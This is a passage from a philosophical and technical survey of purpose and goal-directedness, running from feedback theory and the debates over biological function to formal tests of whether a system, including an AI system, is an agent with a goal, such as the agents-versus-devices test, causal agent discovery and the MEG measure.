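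*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) sets out to describe purpose using only a system's inputs and outputs. It calls behaviour purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the system reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. A torpedo that steers towards its target behaves purposefully in this sense, but a clock does not, because its hands do not move towards any final condition, even though its designer had a purpose. The paper reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the system's distance from the goal acts back on its behaviour so as to reduce that distance.

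Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20°C when the room is at 17°C. The error is 3 degrees, so the heater comes on. As the room warms, the error shrinks to 0 and the heater goes off. If someone then opens a window and the room drops to 18°C, the heater comes on again. It might run for ten minutes on a mild day and for an hour in a frost, but the room ends up near 20°C either way. Reaching the same temperature under different conditions fits the usual definition of goal-directed behaviour, yet every step is an ordinary cause, and nothing in the future has to pull the room towards 20°C. The temperature changes the sensor, the sensor closes a switch, and the switch lets a current through.

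The three researchers also applied the theory to the brain. A machine that chases a moving light can overshoot, overcorrect further the other way, and eventually swing so widely that it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, move in a very similar way when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more and more as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in such movements.

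On this theory, the thermostat, heater and room together have a goal, but the sensor does not, because it changes with the temperature and nothing corrects it if it changes too much. A heart beating by itself is like the clock. In the body, nerves speed the heart up when blood pressure falls and slow it down when pressure rises, so it belongs to a loop that tends towards a steady pressure. But the theory includes no separate notion of what a part is for, so it gives no basis for saying that the heart is *for* pumping.

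The feedback theory also has trouble with very fast actions. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly for any signal from the frog to correct the strike. Rosenblueth and colleagues call the strike purposeful but not teleological, though they also say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that they use "feedback" in two senses, for the signal from the frog that starts the strike and for the signals from a target that keep adjusting a torpedo's course.

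#### Seeking what does not exist

Richard Taylor (1950) raised many objections to the theory in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. (He is not the Charles Taylor who wrote about the crouching cat.) He noted, for example, that under its definition of behaviour, a still object is behaving if the things around it move. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object to nearly everything in their earlier paper.

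His best-known objection is that people can seek what does not exist. A man might search his kitchen for matches when there are none in the house. He is looking for matches, but he is receiving no signals from any, and there are none for him to be near or far from. If having a goal means standing in a relation to another object, he seems to have no goal.

The feedback theory might still explain behavior aimed at a goal that is never reached. If the window stays open all night in January, the room may never get above 18°C. The goal state never exists, but the heater keeps running because the thermostat compares the room's temperature with a stored setting, which exists whether or not the room ever matches it. Yin's *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* defends a version of the feedback theory that could use this reply. In this version, organisms are collections of feedback systems that control their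 own perceptual inputs. The man looking for matches would then be reducing the gap between what he sees and what he would see if he had found them.

This answers the objection, but it requires an explanation of what makes a state in the man's head a target about *matches*. That is a question about intentionality, which a theory of inputs and outputs was supposed to avoid.

A further problem is that feedback does not settle what a system's goal is, even for the thermostat. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the sensor stays above 20°C, the heater stays off, and the room cools to 12°C. Perhaps the thermostat has failed to keep the room warm, or perhaps its goal was only to keep the sensor from getting cold, and it has succeeded. The feedback is the same on either description. We call this a failure because somebody bought the thermostat to heat the room. Taylor likewise thought it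 hard to pick out the goal of a lifeless system without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

Rosenblueth and Wiener considered a car chasing a man to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a person or a set of sensors and controls was steering. It may make no difference to predicting the car's path, but if a person is steering, we know that the purpose is the driver's. Nahas reports that the philosopher Hans Jonas made the similar point that when a pilot steers a ship, the purpose belongs to the pilot, and nobody thinks the two have merged into a single purposeful thing.

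### Wright's formula

The puzzle about the candle depends on why the thermostat is in the room at all. Larry Wright made this kind of fact the basis of a definition in the 1970s. In the version that Godfrey-Smith quotes, to say that the function of X is Z means two things:

- (a) X is there because it does Z.
- (b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

People have hearts because hearts pump blood, and their blood circulates because they have hearts, so pumping is a function of the heart. Thumping meets only the second condition, since nobody has a heart because it thumps. A thermostat's sensor meets both conditions. It is there because it responds to temperature, and the thermostat registers the temperature because the sensor is there. Wright's own examples, which Nahas quotes, include the sweeping second hand on a watch, which is there because it makes seconds easier to read.

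A heart is there because earlier hearts pumped, and the sensor is there because a designer knew what such sensors do. Wright's "because" covers both histories, so the first condition does not put the effect before the cause, even though a heart must exist before it can pump.

According to *Functional explanation*, Wright's formula covers too much because its first condition is too weak. The paper gives an example about a pebble. In a similar case, a pebble in a stream props up a boulder, and the boulder's weight stops the current from washing the pebble away. The pebble is there because it props up the boulder, and the boulder stays up because the pebble is there. By Wright's formula, propping up the boulder is the pebble's function, but it seems to be only a stable accident.

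### Millikan's proper functions

Ruth Millikan's version excludes the pebble, because the pebble is not a copy of earlier pebbles that propped up boulders. As Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, roughly puts it, an item has a "proper function" F if it meets one of two conditions:

1. *Copying.* The item is a copy of earlier items that did F, partly thanks to the features it copies, and it exists because they did F.
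2. *Derivation.* The item comes from something that itself had F as a proper function in the circumstances, and that normally gets F done by producing items of this sort.

The heart meets the first condition because ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped spread the genes for making hearts. The sensor probably meets both. It may be a copy of earlier sensors that manufacturers kept making because they worked. It also comes from a designer's intention to regulate temperature, and Millikan thinks intentions have proper functions that match their content.

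A great advantage of this account is that a thing can have a function it fails to perform. A diseased heart that cannot pump is still for pumping, and a mating display that attracts nobody is still for attracting mates. If we define a thing's function only by what it can do now, it is hard to explain how it could be *supposed* to do something it can't.

Some philosophers object that William Harvey discovered what the heart does without knowing about natural selection. Millikan replies that she is offering a theoretical definition of "function", like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, rather than analysing what people have in mind when they use the word. People could recognise water long before they knew any chemistry.

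Millikan's account also applies to behaviour, which brings it closer to goals. A bacterium's longer swims up a gradient have the proper function of bringing it to food, because ancestors that swam this way ate and divided. Bruiger's fly escapes the swatter for a reason of the same sort. (Whether training gives an artificial network a suitable history is a question for a later section.)

#### A creature with no history

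Suppose drifting molecules happen to form an exact double of a living woman. On Millikan's definition, the thing that pumps blood in the double's chest has no proper function, because it wasn't copied from anything and nothing with a proper function made it. When the double scratches an itch, the scratching has no proper function either.

Davidson described a replica of himself in 1987 and concluded that it could not recognise his friends or mean anything by the sounds it made. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, quotes him alongside a 1984 passage in which she wrote that such a being would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes. Many philosophers find this conclusion absurd, because no examination of the replica could reveal anything missing.

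Millikan answers that people can mistake the signs of a thing for the thing itself. Acid turns litmus paper red, but that isn't what makes it an acid. In the same way, the double's heart shows every sign of having a purpose but has none. The signs are reliable in practice because nothing nearly as complicated has ever arisen without the right history. Millikan adds that her argument doesn't depend entirely on how unlikely the double is.

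The comparison with litmus would be more convincing if everyone agreed on what the signs indicate. Chemists have independent evidence about acids, whereas the dispute about the double is over whether history or present workings should count as the underlying fact. Millikan is more convincing if the question is why the thing in its chest is there, because the only answer is chance. The objection is stronger against her account as a theory of goals. From its first minute, the double would walk round a wall to reach food, and would go the other way if someone moved the wall, which is goal-directed behaviour in the ordinary sense. Oddly, the double's children would seem to have hearts with proper functions, since they would exist partly because their parent's heart pumped.

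### Cummins's functions without purposes

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins argued that earlier writers relied on two assumptions they had rarely defended. One was that naming a part's function explains why the part is there. On his account, a part's function helps explain how the whole system does something. An investigator picks a capacity of the system and breaks it down into simpler capacities of its parts, as in the route-finding program, and each part's function is what it contributes to the chosen capacity.

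The heart's function is to pump, relative to the body's capacity to carry oxygen to its tissues. A thermostat's sensor likewise has the function of registering the temperature, relative to the thermostat's capacity to keep a room at 20°C. These functions don't require the parts or the wholes to have a goal. The double's heart has its function immediately, because a part's function doesn't depend on its history.

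Millikan points out that making rain is arguably the function of clouds in Cummins's sense, because they contribute rain to the cycle that keeps the soil moist, even though clouds have no purpose. Cummins's account also requires that a part be able to perform its function, so a heart too diseased to pump no longer has pumping as its function. A part's function also depends on which capacity is being explained. If a doctor wants to explain how a chest reveals disease to someone with a stethoscope, the heart's function is to make a sound.

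These are serious faults only if both accounts are answers to the same question. Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, treats proper functions and "Cummins functions" as two notions that both seem useful in biology, and Godfrey-Smith also resists merging conceptions of function into one. Cummins's notion suits an engineer who wants to know how the thermostat works, but it doesn't help someone who wants to derive goals from causes, because it isn't meant for that purpose.

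### Parts that maintain one another

The organisational account tries to find purposes in how a living thing works now, without also attributing purposes to clouds. It goes back to Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Kant imagined finding a regular hexagon drawn in the sand of a deserted beach. We would suppose that someone drew it, since wind and waves could have arranged the sand in countless other ways. A living body also looks too orderly to be an accident, but unlike a drawing or a watch, it grows and repairs itself. Kant called such a thing a natural purpose, meaning that it is both cause and effect of itself and that each of its parts is both a means and an end for the others.

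In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described something similar without Kant's vocabulary. They called it autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation* (Djedovic, 2020) defines it as a set of capacities that lets a system organise itself as a coherent whole within the limits of physics. A cell, for example, contains chemicals that make its membrane, and the membrane holds those chemicals in. According to Nahas, later researchers followed a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Varela in using this kind of organisation as a basis for purpose.

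Their central idea is a *constraint*, which is something that directs a process without being altered by it over the period in question. The cylinder of a car engine is a constraint on burning fuel, because it turns a small explosion into the push of a piston. Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio call a set of constraints *closed* if every constraint Cᵢ in it meets two conditions:

- Cᵢ depends directly on at least one other constraint in the set.
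- At least one other constraint in the set depends on Cᵢ.

The heart and lungs are an example of this. The heart directs the flow of blood, and a single beat barely changes the heart's structure. Over a longer period, the heart muscle needs oxygen from the lungs, and the lungs need the blood that the heart pumps. Such a system still takes in food and gives off heat, so it is closed only in the sense that its constraints maintain one another.

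On this account, a living thing has the goal of continuing to exist because its existence depends on what it does. The function of a part is what it contributes to that continued existence. The function of the heart, including the double's heart, is therefore to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound. Clouds have no function because the water cycle, unlike an organism, does not build and maintain the conditions it needs.

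The thermostat doesn't make or mend its sensor, and a warm room doesn't keep the thermostat from rusting, so the sensor has no function within the thermostat. It might get one from a larger loop, in which the thermostat warms people who may replace its worn parts, much as a beaver's dam shelters the beavers that repair it. But Nahas points out that this works less well for a stone that someone picks up, uses once as a hammer and throws away. The stone had a use, but hammering did nothing to preserve it and may even have chipped it.

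Nahas raises a more serious difficulty about action. If the only basic goal is to go on existing, it is unclear what goal a salmon has when it swims upriver to spawn and then dies, or what goal a smoker has in lighting a cigarette. Supporters of a related approach have proposed that habits are also self-maintaining loops, since using a habit strengthens it. But then a diner who waves at a waiter would have the goal of being able to wave again, when the diner wants the waiter to come over. The organisational account explains well why an organism has anything at stake, but it does not yet explain how the organism comes to have a particular goal, such as meeting Carol in Chicago.

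### Goals that explain without causing

The philosopher Denis Walsh thinks it is a mistake to search for a special kind of cause. He and Fermín Fulda have developed the view, which Nahas also builds on, that goal explanations are sound but not causal. Sehon said much the same about human action, but Walsh makes the claim about organisms in general and gives it more structure.

According to Walsh, a good causal explanation identifies a dependable relation, so that changing the cause would change the effect, and describes how the cause produces the effect. A goal explanation has the same form. It identifies how the means depend on the goal, so that a different goal would have led to different behaviour, and shows why the goal requires those means, as cutting wood requires an axe to be hard. William James compares iron filings with Romeo to show how behaviour with a goal differs from behaviour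 without one. Filings drawn to a magnet press against a card that blocks their way and stay there, while Romeo looks for a way round a wall that keeps him from Juliet.

On Nahas's version, a part has a function if it contributes to an agent's goal, so there has to be an agent for the account to apply. Djedovic describes agents as systems that pursue goals by choosing among possible actions in response to what their surroundings offer. A goal here is a state that the agent reaches reliably and by different routes. The heart's function therefore depends on the animal's goals, while the function of a thermostat's sensor depends on the goals of the people who use the thermostat.

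This view easily accounts for salmon and diners, because it allows goals other than survival. But a thermostat also shows a dependable relation between goal and means. If someone turns the dial from 20°C to 15°C, the heater runs less, and we can say why 15°C requires less heat. Walsh could answer that a thermostat isn't an agent, but that would require an independent account of agents, and Nahas admits that the view tends to treat agency as something we can observe, whereas other theories try to explain it. It is also unclear whether the relation between goals and means is independent of causes, since something in Romeo must keep track of where Juliet is when he goes round the wall.

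### Grading goals by how far ahead a system looks

The 1943 paper ranked behaviour by how much prediction it requires. An amoeba merely follows a source, while a cat runs to where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes two predictions, one for the target and one for the stone. In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) build on this ranking and propose that a system's kind of goal-directedness depends on how far its model of the world extends in time.

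The free energy principle is a mathematical framework that describes lasting systems as if they were reducing the mismatch between what they sense and what their model predicts. The surprise of an observation *o* is −ln *p*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is its probability under the model. An observation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6. Surprise is often too hard to calculate directly, so the theory uses a quantity called free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. Keeping free energy low therefore keeps surprise low.

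Some systems reduce free energy only from moment to moment. Others model the consequences of different possible actions and act to keep the free energy they expect in future low. According to Beni and Friston, only systems of the second kind have the full sort of agency that involves planning. In their words, "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot". Evolution can't have goals either, although the same mathematics can describe it. On this view, a goal is a future state that the system intends and may never reach, so the view also accounts for the man looking for matches.

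An ordinary thermostat reacts to the present temperature, so it ranks near the bottom of the scale. A heating controller that used a weather forecast to compare several plans for the night would rank higher. The sensor and the heart have no model of the results of their activity, so neither has a goal in this sense. The proposal also does not explain what either part is for.

The scale is useful because it replaces a yes-or-no question with one about degrees and kinds. But a system that looks further ahead doesn't obviously have more of a goal. A chess program may examine positions twenty moves away while a hungry dog thinks only of the bowl in front of it, yet few people would conclude that the program cares more about winning than the dog does about eating. Also, the depth of a model can show that a system has a goal only if the system actually contains the model, and not if a scientist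 can merely describe it as if it did.

The theories give these answers about the two parts and about the double's heart:

| Theory | Heart | Thermostat's sensor | Heart of the accidental double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback (Rosenblueth and colleagues) | No goal of its own, but belongs to a loop that has one | No goal of its own, but belongs to a loop that has one | Same as an ordinary heart |
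| There because of what it does (Wright) | Function | Function | No function at first |
| History of copying or derivation (Millikan) | Function, even when diseased | Function, even when broken | No function |
| Contribution to a capacity (Cummins) | Function, while it can pump | Function, while it works | Function |
| Parts that maintain one another (organisational account) | Function | None within the thermostat, perhaps one through its users | Function |
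| Goals explain without causing (Walsh, Nahas) | Function, from the animal's goals | Function, from its users' goals | Function, if the double is an agent |
| Reach of the system's model (Beni and Friston) | No goal, and no account of functions | No goal, and no account of functions | Same as an ordinary heart |

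## Formal tests for whether a system has a goal

People readily see goals, even where there are none. In the 1940s Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a two-and-a-half-minute silent cartoon of two triangles and a disk moving in and around a rectangle. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* describes how viewers called the shapes aggressive, shy or brave, talked of chasing and escaping, and told remarkably similar stories. The impression also depends partly on how people watch the film. *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution* reports that people who watched such a film through a virtual-reality headset seemed to form stronger emotional connections with the shapes than people who watched on a screen.

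Scientists make similar mistakes. In 2013 Deborah Kelemen and colleagues found that physical scientists accepted more false explanations that gave nature a purpose, such as that trees make oxygen so that animals can breathe, when they had to judge them under time pressure. A formal test would replace such impressions with a calculation or experiment that anyone could repeat.

### Device or agent?

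Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn two of Dennett's stances into rival hypotheses about a system. A *device* follows a rule that takes it from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An *agent* chooses the outputs that best serve some goal, though it may sometimes slip. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing hypotheses against evidence, then gives the probability of each. If both are equally likely to begin with, the formula is:

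P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose a dot on a grid takes five steps to the right, towards a target. An agent that wants the target and takes the best step 90% of the time would do this with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A dot that picks one of the four directions at random would do it with probability 0.25⁵, or about 0.001. If we compare these two explanations and treat them as equally likely beforehand, the probability that the dot is an agent is over 99%. But a device that always goes right would take these steps with probability 1. If we compare the agent with this device in the same way, the probability that the dot is an agent is only 0.59/1.59, or 37%.

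Moving the target helps to distinguish an agent from a device that always goes right, but watching for longer does not. After ten steps to the right, the probability of the agent hypothesis falls to 26%, because an agent would probably have slipped by then. If the target jumps to the dot's left and the dot turns round and follows it, the dot cannot be a device that always goes right. If the dot keeps going right, it is doing exactly what such a device would do, whereas an agent would have to slip in that direction five times in a row, which has a probability of about 0.00000004.

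Orseau and colleagues made a triangle move around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, then compared two large families of hypotheses about its path. In one family, the triangle was a device that could react only to its own last move and to whatever was in the next cell, which still allows over 10¹⁴ different rules. In the other, it was an agent that could want any one of the balloons. The researchers averaged the predictions within each family, so a family that could have fit almost any path gained little support from fitting this one.

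| What the triangle did | More probable | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | Agent | Over 100 trillion to 1 |
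| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

These verdicts are sensible, but some of them depend on which hypotheses the researchers included. The triangle that changed balloons would have been classified as a device if the researchers had not allowed agents to change goals. The random triangle was classified as a device because the test allowed only two answers, although giving each of the four possible steps an equal chance would have predicted its path better than either the agent or the device hypotheses did.

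The limit on what the devices could sense matters even more. "Step towards the target" also maps inputs to outputs, and a dot that followed this rule would keep up with a moving target as well as any agent. The devices in the experiment couldn't follow that rule because they couldn't see distant balloons. A thermostat is a borderline case for the same reason, since the rule "if the room is too cold, turn on the heat" is about as short as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature".

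Orseau and colleagues contrast the thermostat with the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network picks strong moves without searching ahead, so it is purely reactive, but its goal can be stated in a few words, while its rule is a huge list of numbers. If this is right, reactive behaviour is not a sure sign that a system lacks a goal, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) is wrong to treat it as one at the lowest level of its graded test of AI systems.

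In the most general version of Orseau and colleagues' test, a device can be any computer program, and shorter programs start out more probable. A device can therefore be a program that works out the best route to a goal and takes it. Describing an agent as such a device makes the description longer only by the length of the planning code, so the evidence that a system is an agent rather than a device can't exceed a fixed limit, however long someone watches it. The researchers suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute, which reduces the problem.

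### A causal definition of agents

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this test considers only what a system actually does. A rock might happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It is then ideal for stopping the water, and the test may count it as an agent. But if the pipe had been wider, the rock would have stayed the same size. Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. (A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in each situation.)

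The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so when the mouse steps left or right, it has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of ending up on the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it steps left, its chance is 0.30.

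Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse ends up on the side it chose only a quarter of the time. Stepping left now gives it the better chance of reaching the cheese on the right. A mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the ice will start stepping left, but a clockwork mouse that always steps right will not.

#### How the procedure works

An ordinary causal diagram of this example has one node each for the mouse's step, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism node* for each, which represents how that node gets its value. The step's mechanism is the mouse's policy, the position's mechanism is the chance of slipping, and the cheese's mechanism is where the cheese tends to be.

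The mouse can learn about a change in a mechanism because the change lasts for many runs, whereas a change in an ordinary node happens in one run, after the mouse has finished learning. If the mouse's policy changes when the ice does, the diagram gets an arrow from the mechanism for position to the policy. This arrow runs in the opposite direction to the one from the step to the position. The diagram can therefore show that the mouse steps because of where it will end up, even though the future doesn't affect the past.

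An experimenter could find the agents in a system as follows:

1. List the variables, and give each one a mechanism node.
2. Pick two nodes. Hold all the others fixed, change the first, and see whether the second changes. If it does, draw an arrow from the first to the second. Repeat this for every pair.
3. For each arrow from one mechanism to another, stop the first mechanism's variable from affecting anything else. If the second mechanism no longer responds, the variable mattered only as a means to something else.
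4. Now stop the second mechanism's variable from affecting anything. If that mechanism still responds, it is not responding for the sake of any effect.
5. If an arrow passes both checks, the variable at its start is a goal and the variable at its end is a decision. Decisions and goals that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The arrow from the ice to the mouse's policy fails the check in step 3, because the mouse has no reason to care about the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The arrow from the cheese's location to the policy passes both checks, so the procedure correctly identifies getting the cheese as the goal.

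Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right agents under certain assumptions, two of which are demanding. Every agent must always do what is best for its goal, and the experimenter must be able to change any mechanism in a way the agents can take into account. Real animals and trained networks rarely meet either condition exactly, so for now the procedure seems more useful for checking someone's diagram of an AI system than for testing a real mouse.

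Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, but the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room and make the room colder. Its designers, however, would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most AI systems that learn by trial and error, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy no longer changes. Like Wright and Millikan, they trace a thing's purpose to its history, but they count that history as part of the agent.

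#### Two agents in one learner

The procedure is relevant to whether parts of a system can have their own goals. Some AI systems learn with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor picks an action. In Kenton and colleagues' model, the actor's goal is to pick an action with a high predicted reward, and the critic's goal is to predict rewards accurately. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 3 for going left and 5 for going right. The actor goes right, and the actual reward is 2. The actor's score is the predicted reward, 5, and the critic's score is −(2 − 5)² = −9.

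The procedure identifies two agents here, the actor and the critic. If actions start to have different effects, the critic should change its ratings. The actor should change only if the ratings do. On this definition, a learner's parts can be agents, and neither part has the whole learner's goal of getting reward.

But Kenton and colleagues also describe a simpler diagram of the same learner that leaves out the critic's ratings. That diagram has only one agent, which pursues reward, and they accept both diagrams as accurate. They also chose the two parts' goals when they set up the model, so the example shows that the procedure can recover goals someone has already specified, not that a trained network contains two agents. The procedure can also count too few agents. If a person and a robot assistant share a goal, it counts them as one agent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge is a mistake.

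### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that Kenton and colleagues never say what makes something a mechanism. This matters because the same program can count as an agent or not, depending on what is treated as part of a mechanism. The route-finding program described earlier takes a different route when someone moves a wall. If the walls are part of the mechanism that turns moves into positions, the program changes its policy when its moves have different effects, so it is an agent. If the walls are an ordinary input, the program has a single policy that covers every layout, so it is not.

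Their own measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, does without mechanism nodes and gives a number instead of a yes or no. Behaviour is directed at a goal, in this sense, to the extent that the goal helps to predict it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose which variables are the system's decisions, and write down a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how well it meets the supposed goal.
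2. For every average utility that a policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) These policies represent pursuing the goal at every level of skill, with no other assumptions about how the system behaves.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract how well a random guess would have predicted it.

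For a single decision with n options, the formula is:

MEG = max E[ln q(action)] − ln(1/n)

Here q(action) is the probability that a policy from step 2 gives the action, E is the average over what the system actually does, and "max" means using the policy that makes this average highest. If there are several decisions, their contributions add up.

Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The policies in step 2 choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × utility), where β measures how reliably the policy pursues the goal. The best prediction comes from β = ln 2, which gives the side with the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average of ln q is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A 50/50 guess gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's score is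 −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the measure has three main properties:

- *Scale does not matter.* Doubling every utility, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves the score unchanged.
- *The score has limits.* It is 0 for a system that acts at random. It is highest for a system that always takes the best action when there is only one best action. For five moves with four options each, the maximum is 5 × ln 4, or about 6.9.
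- *A system can't be directed at something it can't affect.* The score in such a case is always 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign would distinguish the two mice. Comparing scores across tasks is harder, because a longer task allows a higher score even if the system pursues its goal no more consistently.

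They also tested the measure on a simulated grid with a cliff and a gusty wind. They worked out the best policy for reaching a single goal square, then did the same after enlarging the goal to two, three and four squares. The score for the actual goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 18.9 with four. This makes sense because more policies succeed when the task is easier, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach the goal.

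When the researchers instead had a program search for whichever goal fitted the behaviour best, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policies for the larger goals always headed for the nearest goal squares, so they looked like policies for reaching only those squares. In these cases, the best-fitting goal was narrower than the one the researchers had built the policy to pursue.

### Missing cheese, black holes and a second mouse

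Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, challenge the measure with variations on the mouse.

If there is no cheese, no route leads to it, so all routes are equally good and a mouse wandering aimlessly looks the same as one hunting for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, under the definition, any agent is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. They accept in a footnote that the measure gives a score of 0 here, but reply that 0 is also the highest possible score, so it shows only that all behaviours are *equally* directed at the cheese.

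That reading of the score is strained, because a score of 0 means that the supposed goal does not help to predict the behaviour, which is correct for a mouse that wanders aimlessly. The real difficulty is that a hungry mouse searching every corner also scores 0. This mouse resembles Richard Taylor's man who looks for matches in a house that has none. Measuring the two mice only in this grid would not distinguish them, but an experimenter could do so by testing them in other grids, some of which contain cheese.

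In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. If the only outcome in the model is falling in, the mouse can't affect it and scores 0 for that goal. If the model also includes which side the mouse falls in from, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 for the goal of falling in from the left. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on what the modeller includes, but this is a weaker objection than it seems, because the two scores are for different goals.

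In their last variation, two mice move at the same time, and each mouse's decision depends on the other's. The causal diagram therefore contains a loop, and the usual calculations don't work. Game theory offers ways to handle this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Dividing time into small steps would remove the loop, since each mouse could react only to the other's previous step, but the best policy for one mouse would still depend on the other's policy. This is a serious practical problem for measuring goals in groups of people or AI systems, but it does not show that the mice have no goals.

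Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Experimenters can distinguish some of these possibilities by offering the mouse cream cheese or by feeding it first. But they can always describe the goal in more detail than they have tested. The same problem arose with the candle under the thermostat, where the feedback did not show whether the goal was a warm room or a warm sensor.

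Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained other programs to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that systems can pursue the same goal in too many ways for such a method to work. But sorting data points into two groups is a poor example of a goal, because it involves no outcome that the network could reach by another route.

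### A goal for every system

A mathematical result in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) poses a more general problem. The paper considers any system that receives inputs and produces outputs, possibly with some randomness. To interpret the system as an agent, an observer imagines an event that counts as success and an environment that the system might believe it is in, which need not resemble the real one. The interpretation is permissible if the system's policy gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in the imagined environment.

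Every system has at least one permissible interpretation. For example, it can be interpreted as having a goal that it cannot achieve whatever it does, which makes every policy equally good. That interpretation is trivial, so McGregor and colleagues also ask when a system's policy is the *only* best one for some goal. This is true of exactly those systems that behave without randomness.

In the first part of the proof, the system is deterministic. An observer can imagine an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behavior makes success impossible, so the system's policy is the only optimal one. In the second part, the system behaves randomly, which means its policy is a mixture of deterministic policies. If the mixture is optimal, each policy in it is also optimal, so the mixture is not the only optimal policy.

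A dot that always moves right is a perfect agent if we suppose it believes that a single step in any other direction would ruin everything. McGregor, timorl and Virgo argue in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) that this casts doubt on whether the method Orseau and colleagues propose can tell agents from other systems.

Orseau and colleagues agree that every system can be described either way. Their test compares how *well* the descriptions work, and an imagined environment tailored to every step of the dot's path explains nothing. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet determine which interpretations are better than others. They suspect the answer involves limits on what a system can do. For example, suppose a driver must take the second exit but can't remember whether the first has gone by. Always turning off and never turning off both fail. Turning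 off with an even chance at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver with no memory can do. A random policy can therefore be the only best one for a system with limited memory.

They also show that the beliefs an observer attributes to a system can depend on its goal. Suppose that a system gains nothing from succeeding more than once, and that it may already have succeeded but can't tell. Action A would bring a second success if it has already succeeded, and action B would bring a first success if it hasn't. The system should choose B even if it has probably succeeded, and to an observer it would then seem convinced that it had not.

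Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a stricter test of a system's internal states. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which some of the facts are hidden from the decision-maker.) An observer must match each state with a belief about the hidden facts. When the system receives an input, its new state must match the belief given by Bayes' rule, and its output must always be the best action given its belief and the supposed goal.

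In one of Biehl and Virgo's examples, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1. The machine takes one action if the number is below about 0.12 and another action otherwise. Biehl and Virgo show that the number changes exactly as the probability of a certain hidden fact should, and that the machine's choices are the best ones for a particular set of rewards.

Far fewer interpretations will pass this test, because the machine's inner workings must also fit the interpretation. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' definition, the test doesn't depend on how anyone made the machine. But the hidden facts and the rewards exist only in the interpretation, so the machine never receives the rewards.

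### What the tests measure

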